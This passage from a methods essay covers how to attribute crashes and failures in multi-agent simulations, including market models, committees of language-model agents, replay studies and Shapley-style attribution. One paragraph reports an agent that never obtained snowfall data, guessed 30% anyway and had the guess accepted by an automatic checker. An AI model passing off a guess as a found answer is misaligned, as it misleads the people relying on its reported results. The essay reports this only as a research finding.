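| Programme | Outcome | Reduction in runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, 10% coverage | Mothers' deaths | 38-fold |
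| The same, 90% coverage | Mothers' deaths | 3-fold |
| Vaccination, 5% coverage | Infections | Over 10-fold |
| Vaccination, 90% coverage | Infections | About 20% |
| Male circumcision against HIV, after 5 years | Infections averted | 24-fold |
| The same, after 20 years | Infections averted | 2.3-fold |
| The same, after 50 years | Infections averted | 1.4-fold |

The savings were greatest when the programme had affected few people, and they shrank as its effects spread through the population.

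The simple feedback model shows a similar pattern. Suppose the outcome is the variance of the gap over a long run, the news is normally distributed, and both runs receive the same news. The savings compared with independent runs are then as follows, for a market that starts with a loop gain of 0.9:

| Gain of the removed trader | Loop gain afterwards | Correlation between paired outcomes | Reduction in runs needed |
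|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 91-fold |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.8-fold |
| 0.5 (agent A) | 0.4 | 0.59 | 1.1-fold |

A correlation of 0.94 reduces the number of runs needed by much less than a factor of ten here because the two runs have unequal variances. Removing A makes the market so calm that almost all the noise comes from the original run, and the run without A varies too little to cancel much of it. Common random numbers are therefore most useful for measuring the effect of one small trader among many, and least useful for measuring the effect of removing a whole strategy class. However, large effects are easier to detect even without common random numbers.

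Common random numbers also reduced the number of Klein and colleagues' paired runs that suggested continuing the circumcision programme would cause extra infections, from many with a single generator to very few. Klein and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to real chains of events in the simulation, since preventing one infection can change who later infects whom.

### Sensitivity that remains

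Some systems are so sensitive that a trivial change leads to a different outcome even when every random draw matches. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) found this in committees of five language-model agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose one of three options. They ran a small model on their own hardware, with settings that made exact reruns identical, so chance played no part. They then reworded or reformatted each of 12 questions to produce 20 versions with the same meaning.

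The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and different versions of the same question often led to different recommendations. When the agents judged independently, without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to amplify small differences. In further tests with commercial models, letting each agent see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the divergence in all four scenarios.

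Removing almost any member of such a committee could change its decision. A researcher who wants to show that one member was special should therefore compare the effect of removing it with the effect of a trivial change. If rewording the question reverses the decision in 30% of runs and removing an agent reverses it in 32%, the removal is little evidence that the agent was special.

### Early and late acts

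Small early differences can also become permanent, as an urn of coloured balls shows. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the long run, the share of red balls settles towards a value that nobody can know in advance, and from this start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The economist Brian Arthur used urns of this kind to model market shares, according to *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states*.

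This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order and timing of earlier events. If the urn holds n balls, r of them red, the expected share after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The expected share of red balls stays the same from one draw to the next, so the expected final share equals the present share. Adding one red ball by hand to an evenly split urn of n balls raises the expected final share by 1/(2(n + 1)). With two balls in the urn, the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, an effect of 0.167. With 100 balls, it rises from 50/100 to 51/101, an effect of 0.005.

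The first ball gets a score 34 times as high as the second, even though the two acts are identical. The same could happen to two traders who follow the same rule and place the same order, if one is in a young market and the other in a mature one. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) describes a similar effect in urns with other strengths of reinforcement, where only large initial markets behave predictably and very young ones are intrinsically random.

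Both scores are correct for the acts they describe, but they are misleading as a comparison of the traders' conduct. To compare conduct, the researcher should vary when each trader enters the market and average the scores over the entry times. Shapley attribution doesn't do this automatically, because its orderings determine only which agents are present in each run, not when events happen within it.

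In the simple feedback model, the loop gain determines whether early or recent acts matter more. Old shocks fade when the gain is below 1, so recent shocks dominate. When the gain is above 1, old shocks keep growing, so early ones dominate.

### One crash or the chance of a crash

An investigator may want to know whether a trader caused a particular recorded crash, while a regulator may want to know how much the trader raises the probability of crashes in general. The two can need different tests. Suppose a researcher runs a market 100 times with the trader and 100 times without, using common random numbers:

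| | Crash without the trader | No crash without the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with the trader | 8 | 12 |
| No crash with the trader | 2 | 78 |

The trader raises the frequency of crashes from 10% to 20%, which answers the regulator's question. Of the 20 crashes with the trader, 12 would not have happened without it and 8 would have happened anyway. In two other runs, the trader prevented a crash. The investigator needs to know whether the recorded crash is one of the 12 or one of the 8.

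The two frequencies alone don't determine these numbers, because 20% and 10% could arise if only 10 of the crashes depended on the trader or if all 20 did. Matched draws are therefore essential for explaining a single crash, as Buffalo and colleagues argue for individual effects in general. They are convenient but not necessary for estimating averages.

If the draws in this example were completely misaligned, each pair would consist of two unrelated runs. On average, about 18 of the 20 crashes would then seem to depend on the trader, because an unrelated run is calm 90% of the time. The frequencies would still be right, so the researcher could not tell from them that the explanations of individual crashes were wrong.

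### Markets that end calm or in collapse

Average outcomes can be misleading when runs end in one of two very different ways, because the average may not be close to the result of any run. Suppose prices fall by 2% in calm runs and by 40% in collapses. A trader that raises the frequency of collapse from 10% to 20% increases the average fall from 5.8% to 9.6%. Another trader that deepens every fall by 3.8 percentage points, without making collapses more frequent, has the same average effect. A regulator would probably treat these traders very differently.

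It is better to report how often the market collapses with and without the trader, together with the distribution of falls in calm runs and in collapses. If removing a trader prevents only the mildest collapses, the remaining ones are deeper on average, even though the removal made no run worse. Comparing paired runs avoids the mistake of concluding that the removal deepened the collapses.

Each frequency also needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions and still works when events are rare. In the example with 100 pairs, the 95% intervals are 13% to 29% with the trader and 6% to 17% without. Because the runs are paired, the researcher can judge the trader's effect from the interval for the paired difference, which is roughly 3 to 17 percentage points. That interval excludes zero, even though the two separate intervals overlap.

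The researcher can obtain such an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing pairs at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculating the difference, thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Resampling whole pairs is important because the runs within a pair are related. The researcher could also apply McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one run crashed and the other did not. Here 12 pairs had a crash only with the trader and 2 only without it. If the trader had no effect on crash frequency, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

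### Rerunning language-model agents

Common random numbers are harder to use with language-model agents. A model's temperature controls the randomness of its word choices. Shah notes that rounding errors and the way providers process requests in batches can make hosted models vary between runs even at temperature zero, where researchers often expect identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example from a programming task, in which two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "search" and the other with "check". Only one of the runs succeeded.

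Differences in set-up can also make results vary between runs. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), agents' conversations still varied between runs at temperature zero, partly because each run gave the agents new names.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur when a run is repeated. They collected 536 failed runs by three systems of language-model agents, mostly on web-based tasks. Rerunning the whole task at temperature zero reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure, then letting the agents continue, raised this to 81%. The improvement was larger when there were more steps to replay, but in 71% of cases there were only two or three.

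Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 39 failed at least once. A researcher who removed an agent from one of these runs and then saw the run fail could easily blame the removal for a failure that would have happened anyway.

Given three attempts, plain reruns succeeded on only 6.9% of the failed tasks, while a single correction at a step with visible trouble succeeded on 20.2%. Even a successful rerun may leave the original fault in place. In one case, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve but never obtained the data. In a rerun, they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the answer.

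### Placebo reruns and exact restoration

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this problem by giving every correction its own control. It uses a simulated online shop in which an agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. After a failure, the program restores the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action there and lets the same agent continue in five separate runs. It also does five runs from the agent's original action at that step. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

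Thirteen language models each proposed one correction for each of 62 failures. Corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than a placebo that replayed the agent's own action at the same steps. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, this would have looked like a useful repair, although it didn't change the action. Because the placebo's success rate depended heavily on the step, falling to about 4.5% at the steps Grok chose, a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it from every result.

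These averages are more reliable than the individual scores. If one of five continuations succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 4% to 62%. Even with averages, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis also point out that a correction can work without being made at the original cause. An agent that skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40 can succeed if someone corrects either step.

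*CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps and reruns the later ones, in tasks such as mathematics and programming. According to Canale and Soulis, neither this method nor the similar ones they reviewed compares the result with a placebo at the same step.

Shah's method of drawing a new action from the same model, described earlier as a replacement baseline, also redraws every later decision. An irrelevant early step can then seem important only because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new draw still changes the probability of failure by more than chance would explain. This rule found the decisive step in a small artificial example with a known answer, but Shah did not validate it on real agents. Common random numbers would separate a step's own effect from this second chance, but Shah leaves them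 for future work because they are hard to apply once the agents' conversations have diverged.

Restoring a run to an earlier state is also difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to an earlier event should change that event and run the agent again, and should also measure whether the restored run matches the original. In their test, a fixed program replaced the agent, and its tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 saved states, and all passed an exact comparison with the originals. The restored copies agreed with one another in every case, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

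The saved states lacked only the position in the random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, all 24 matched. The final grades had been the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that the answer also depends on what counts as a match. They replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in a simulated set of phone apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the recorded text, databases and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. When the text didn't have to match, the figures were 66 and 70, because most of the differences were in messages about expired logins. Ignoring these messages is reasonable when the code is fixed, but a live agent might read them and act differently.

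When an exact match is impossible, as it often is with hosted models, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing distributions. The researcher runs the simulation many times from the restored state without changes and checks that the results are similar to those of the original system.

These replay studies all concern agents that fail at tasks, and none involves a price that falls because other agents are selling. We can therefore learn little about simulated crashes from their success and repair rates, but a researcher could use the same design in a market. The program would restore the market to the moment before a suspicious trade, then run it forward 50 times with the original trade and 50 times with a hold instead, with all the traders making new decisions afterwards. The runs with the original trade are the placebo, and measure how often the market crashes from that point when the trade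 is left in place. In Tang and colleagues' market of 10 agents and about 27 steps, testing one trade halfway through a run would require about 13,500 decisions.

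## Which outcome is attributed, and whether it was runaway feedback

Many removal tests measure volatility. A drop in volatility after a researcher removes an agent doesn't show that the agent was feeding a loop, because prices should also move in response to news.

Suppose news raises an asset's value by 10. An informed trader buys until the price has risen by the full 10 in a single step. Without this trader, the others learn more slowly, and the price rises in four steps of 2.5. The squared price changes, a simple measure of volatility, total 100 with the trader and 4 × 2.5² = 25 without. The pricing error, which is the gap between price and value after each step, is zero throughout with the trader. Without the trader, the errors are 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0, and their squares total 87.5.

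Now suppose there is no news, but a credulous trader believes a false rumour and pushes the price up by 10. The other traders bring it back in four steps of 2.5. Without the credulous trader, the price never moves:

| Market | Squared price changes | Squared pricing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real news, informed trader present | 100 | 0 |
| Real news, informed trader removed | 25 | 87.5 |
| False rumour, credulous trader present | 125 | 187.5 |
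| False rumour, credulous trader removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the informed trader cuts volatility by three quarters but makes prices less accurate. It also stops no runaway feedback, because the trader was reacting to news and not to other traders. A test that measured only volatility would still attribute amplification to both traders.

The simple feedback model avoids this problem because its outcome is the variance of the gap between price and value. Many richer simulations measure movements in the price itself. In *Rock around the Clock*, the fall in volatility when the fast traders are removed could by itself mean that they had been bringing information into the price. This is unlikely because they buy or sell at random, so the direction of their orders carries no information about value. The crashes also soon reversed, whereas a price drop justified by bad news would be expected to last.

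### Measuring unjustified movement

The most direct measure is the price's deviation from a known fundamental value. *FinEvo* (2026), a simulated market of competing trading strategies, calculates it as (P − P*)/P*, where P is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices and P* is the fundamental value, which the simulator supplies. One class of traders uses this deviation to decide when to trade, but a researcher could also use it as the outcome of a removal test. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) averages the squared difference between the price and the true election outcome over 100 steps of trading by 100 agents.

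The price can deviate far from the asset's value when few traders are informed. In one run from *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), with informedness set at 1%, the price stayed above the asset's value for about half the run and later fell below it. Orders in this simulation make further orders more likely, which helped the underpricing develop.

But a large deviation can occur without feedback, as it does in the market without the informed trader. A better test for amplification is to apply a shock that carries no information about value and measure how far the price moves. Wang and Saxena could do this easily because the stock in their simulation is always worth $100. One of their shocks is a fake headline about a regulator's investigation, which on its own lowers the price by 0.1%. Another is a programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which on its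 own lowers it by 2.6%. If the price falls further when the researcher adds a class of agents, the extra fall comes from the agents' reactions. A trader who knows the true value would buy during the fall and correctly get a negative score.

Agents who sell after such a shock may still be acting reasonably, because they can't tell that the original seller knows nothing. In a real market, a large unexplained sale is sometimes a warning.

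The researcher can also measure how long the gap persists after the shock ends. In the two-agent market, the gap takes 6.6 steps to halve with A and B present and less than one step with B alone. A gap that keeps growing after the shock ends is the clearest sign of runaway feedback. A gap that shrinks slowly is more ambiguous, because trend followers could be sustaining it or value traders could be slow to correct it. To tell these apart, the researcher can record the suspected class's trades in a run without the shock and replay them in the run with it. The gap then closes sooner if the class was sustaining it and later if the class was correcting it.

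When the underlying value changes during a run, a removal test could report error during the adjustment separately from error in quiet periods, since an agent might speed up the adjustment to news but add noise the rest of the time. In the market of language-model agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the value jumps at preset times and is otherwise constant. The paper's formula for long-run variance covers only the noise that remains after the price has caught up.

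### Why real markets rarely supply the value

The fundamental value in a simulation is known because the researcher wrote the rule that generates it. In a real market, the value of a share depends on all its future dividends, which are unknown when the price is set.

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, tried to get around this with hindsight. Let p be the price of US shares and p* the present value of the dividends that companies later paid, both adjusted for long-run growth. If p is the best possible forecast of p*, then the forecast error u = p* − p can't be correlated with p, because investors could otherwise use the correlation to improve the forecast. The variances therefore add up:

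var(p*) = var(p) + var(u).

So the price should vary no more than p* does. In data from 1871 to 1979, the price varied far more. Even in the Great Depression, dividends were substantially below their growth path in only four years, which can't justify the fall in prices between 1929 and 1932.

But p* is an estimate. Dividends continue indefinitely, so Shiller had to assume a value for 1979 and work backwards. He also discounted future dividends at a constant rate, but if the rate changes, prices can vary a lot even when dividends are stable, as a Nobel Prize (2018) background article explains. So the dispute is partly about what the right value was. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, found that the excess volatility was smaller but still strong between 1963 and 2018.

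Even if Shiller was right about a century of prices, his method doesn't give a removal test the true value at 2:45 on the afternoon of a crash.

Researchers who study real markets can look for price reversals instead, since a justified price change should not reverse. *Individual Investors and Volatility*, by Foucault, Sraer and Thesmar, uses a French reform that made speculation relatively more expensive for retail investors. This is about as close as real markets usually come to removing a class of traders. The daily volatility of the affected stocks fell by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) relative to other stocks. That fall alone could have been a bad sign, as the example of the informed trader shows, but price reversals and the effect of each trade on the price also became smaller, which suggests that the retail investors had been adding noise.

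### Variance, peak fall, cascade size and thresholds

Even when the value is known, the researcher has to reduce the run to a single number. Suppose an outsider sells once per step for five steps in the two-agent market, each sale pushes the price down by 1, and there is no other news. The largest gap between price and value is then 1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴, which is 1.00 with neither agent, 1.94 with A alone, 1.65 with B alone and 4.10 with both.

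The interaction effect accounts for 1.51 of the total amplification of 3.10, or about half. For the same two agents, its share was 88% when the outcome was long-run variance, so leave-one-out removal and Shapley attribution differ correspondingly more for that outcome.

Now suppose the outcome is 1 if the gap passes some threshold and 0 otherwise:

| Gap that counts as a crash | Leave-one-out effects of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
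|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| More than 1.8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| More than 3 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| More than 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The agents are the same in every row. At a threshold of 1.5, either agent alone is enough to cause a crash; at 1.8, only A is; and at 3, it takes both. In a simulation with randomness, these changes are more gradual because the outcome is a probability of crashing. A researcher who reports results for one threshold should still repeat the test with higher and lower ones, including when experts chose the threshold, as in Tang and colleagues' study.

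Some thresholds come from the market itself, not from the definition. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) introduces a distressed seller into a simulated market and measures the time until a second flash crash. As the researchers varied the traders' borrowing, capital or margin rules one at a time, the market shifted abruptly from stable to unstable. Near such a threshold, a small agent can have a very large effect. The time until the second crash is a useful outcome because it also shows how much time a regulator would have to react. It was often short, which suggests that precautions would work better than intervention during a crisis.

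A regulator probably cares most about peak fall, but it depends on a single moment in each run, so estimating it tends to take more runs than estimating an average over the whole run. Longer runs also have deeper peak falls simply because they offer more chances for a deep fall.

Cascade size can't exceed the size of the population. Once a rumour reaches everyone, adding another enthusiastic spreader has no effect on cascade size, however much that person would have mattered in a more sceptical population. Like volatility, cascade size also doesn't measure whether the movement was justified, so a fire warning and a hoax that each reach 1,000 people get the same number.

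Which policy looks best can also depend on the outcome measured. *Market stability vs. market resilience* tested circuit breakers, transaction taxes and other measures aimed at high-frequency traders, and found a trade-off between preventing instability and recovering from it. The trade-off sometimes disappears when the researcher combines the frequency and duration of crashes into a single measure. In *Rock around the Clock*, crashes lasted longer but became much rarer when fast traders had to leave their orders in place for 20 sessions instead of one, so the total time in a crash fell from about 124 minutes per run to 24.

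### When the loop gain reaches 1

Long-run variance is a poor outcome for studying runaway feedback because it does not exist once runaway feedback begins. The three trend followers have gains of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, which sum to g = 1.25. The formula 1/(1 − g²) then gives −1.78, but a variance cannot be negative.

Removing any of the three trend followers makes the variance finite, so each has an infinite leave-one-out effect. If a fourth with a gain of 0.7 joins, the variance stays infinite whichever one is removed, so each leave-one-out effect is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Shapley attribution also fails because there is no finite total to divide.

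The same limit applies to other measures of lasting harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of AI agents in which each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average losses. This multiplies the agents' shared risk by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is 0.5. The result holds only when λ is below 1.

A finite time window solves the immediate problem. If the market starts with no gap, the variance after T steps is

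V(T) = 1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^(2T − 2),

which is finite for any gain. But the amount to attribute, and the way Shapley values divide it, now depend on when the researcher stops:

| Steps | Variance with all three | Share of gain 0.6 | Share of gain 0.35 | Share of gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| 5 | 14.8 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 | 152 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 13,373 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

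After two steps, the shares are proportional to the gains. After twenty, they are almost equal, because nearly all of the variance then requires all three traders. The largest trend follower therefore appears mainly responsible over a short window but not over a long one.

In richer simulations, disturbances eventually stop growing because of limits such as traders running out of cash or of shares to sell. The final price then reflects these limits as well as the feedback, and an agent with more shares can get a higher score just because it was the last one still able to sell. I would trust a result more if it were reported for several window lengths, along with whether disturbances were still growing before the limits took effect.

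### From 100 users to 1.67 million

The leave-one-out effect depends on the size of the simulated population as well as the length of the run. In the market of ten traders with gains of 0.09, each trader has an effect of 2.36. If a researcher simulates only five of them to save computing time, each has an effect of 0.11. Doubling their gains to 0.18 restores the original variance of 5.26, but each trader's effect is then 3.19 rather than 2.36.

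*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (May 2026), which shares several authors with the Shapley study of simulated crashes, examines population size using data from 1,671,587 real people who were active on the social network Bluesky during 14 days in April 2026. Each user has three features for a given topic: reach (followers), activity (posts on the topic) and resonance (replies received). All three are on a logarithmic scale, so a user with a million followers has about three times the reach of one with a hundred.

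The team used the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value for quantities that can change gradually. Overbeck and Schindler (2021), in *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations*, had already proposed a rule of this kind for dividing capital requirements in a financial system. Shapley attribution adds whole agents one at a time. Aumann–Shapley attribution raises all the agents together, from a baseline to full strength, and credits each with its part of every small increase. If z lists the agents' features, f is the outcome and the baseline is zero, then

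φ(i) = zᵢ × ∫ (∂f/∂zᵢ)(τz) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

An agent with several features gets the sum of its amounts for each.

In the two-agent market, this means raising both gains in proportion from zero. A gets 2.37 and B gets 1.89, in proportion to their gains, for a total of 4.26. Unlike with the Shapley value, splitting A into two accounts doesn't change A's total. The method still can't attribute long-run variance in a runaway market, because the gain passes through 1 as it rises, which makes the integral infinite.

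The paper applies the method to four indicators:

- The linear indicator is the average of the users' combined features.
- The heat indicator is log(1 + average reach × average activity × average resonance).
- The variance indicator measures how widely the combined features vary between users.
- The Gini indicator is half the average difference between two users' combined features.

Each of these has an exact formula for the users' shares. Under the heat indicator, for example, a user's share is the average of their fractions of total reach, total activity and total resonance. The calculation for a million users takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders.

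The team then repeated the calculation for panels of 100 users, drawn at random from the most visible 5%, to imitate small studies that concentrate on prominent accounts. For a technology topic called Mythos, the heat indicator gave these shares:

| Users by number of followers | Full population | Panel of 100 visible users | Panel of 100 random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
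| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Other 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

The upper two tiers together account for 48% in the panel of visible users and 24% in the full population. The random panels underestimate this share at about 10%, probably because they miss most of the few people who posted about the topic and drew replies. Random panels came close to the full result at 100,000 users. Panels of visible users didn't improve much until they were larger than the pool of about 84,000 from which the team drew them.

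Most of the shift comes from how the visible panels are sampled, according to the paper. About 20 of the 100 users in a visible panel belong to the top 1%, so popular accounts are heavily overrepresented before any attribution begins. The size of the shift under the heat indicator varied a lot between draws. The direction is more reliable, since the top 1% had a larger share in the visible panels for all five topics and all four indicators.

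Under the paper's rescaling theorem, a researcher can always correct the sampled users' shares in the small panel by multiplying them all by the same number if the indicator is an average of separate amounts, one per user. Otherwise, a single number may not work. In the paper's example, three users have features of 1, 1 and 2, and the indicator depends on the products of pairs of features. Their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. In a panel with only the first and third users, each has a share of 50%. The first user's share must be multiplied by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8, so no single number corrects both.

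The paper measured the mismatch left over after the best rescaling, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is none at all:

| Indicator (Mythos) | Top 1% in full population | Top 1% in visible panel | Mismatch after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.1% | 22.5% | 0.00 |
| Heat | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.13 |
| Variance | 9.7% | 78.3% | 0.89 |
| Gini | 5.7% | 63.5% | 0.97 |

The theorem shows only that rescaling fails for some nonlinear indicators. Even a perfect match for the sampled users does not correct the shares of the tiers, because the panel still has the wrong mixture of users. Rescaling can work well for random panels, whose mismatch under the variance indicator was only 0.046 with 100 users.

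More importantly for removal tests, the study differentiates a formula over recorded user features rather than rerunning the society, and it explicitly makes no claim of counterfactual causation. If a popular account had never existed, other people would have posted less or posted about something else, but the formula keeps their posts and replies unchanged, as replaying recorded actions does. A high share means that a user accounts for much of the measured activity, but that activity might still have spread without them.

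The paper also checks small simulations by replacing the five highest-scoring agents' actions with neutral ones and recalculating the indicator. In an economy of 10 agents, this lowered the risk by 75.7% with Aumann–Shapley scores, 77.1% with Shapley scores and 76.1% with leave-one-out scores, compared with 40.0% when the agents were chosen at random. In a network of 1,000 agents, it lowered the risk by 1.5% with both Aumann–Shapley and leave-one-out scores. So there is little sign that the new method is better at finding which agents to change.

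The warning about population size still applies to tests that rerun the simulation. The paper recommends that anyone who says a certain kind of agent drives a phenomenon should either study the phenomenon at its realistic scale or show that the result holds across scales. For a simulated market, a researcher could remove the same strategy class from versions with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 traders, with each class starting with the same share of the money in every version, and see whether the effect stabilizes as the number of traders grows.
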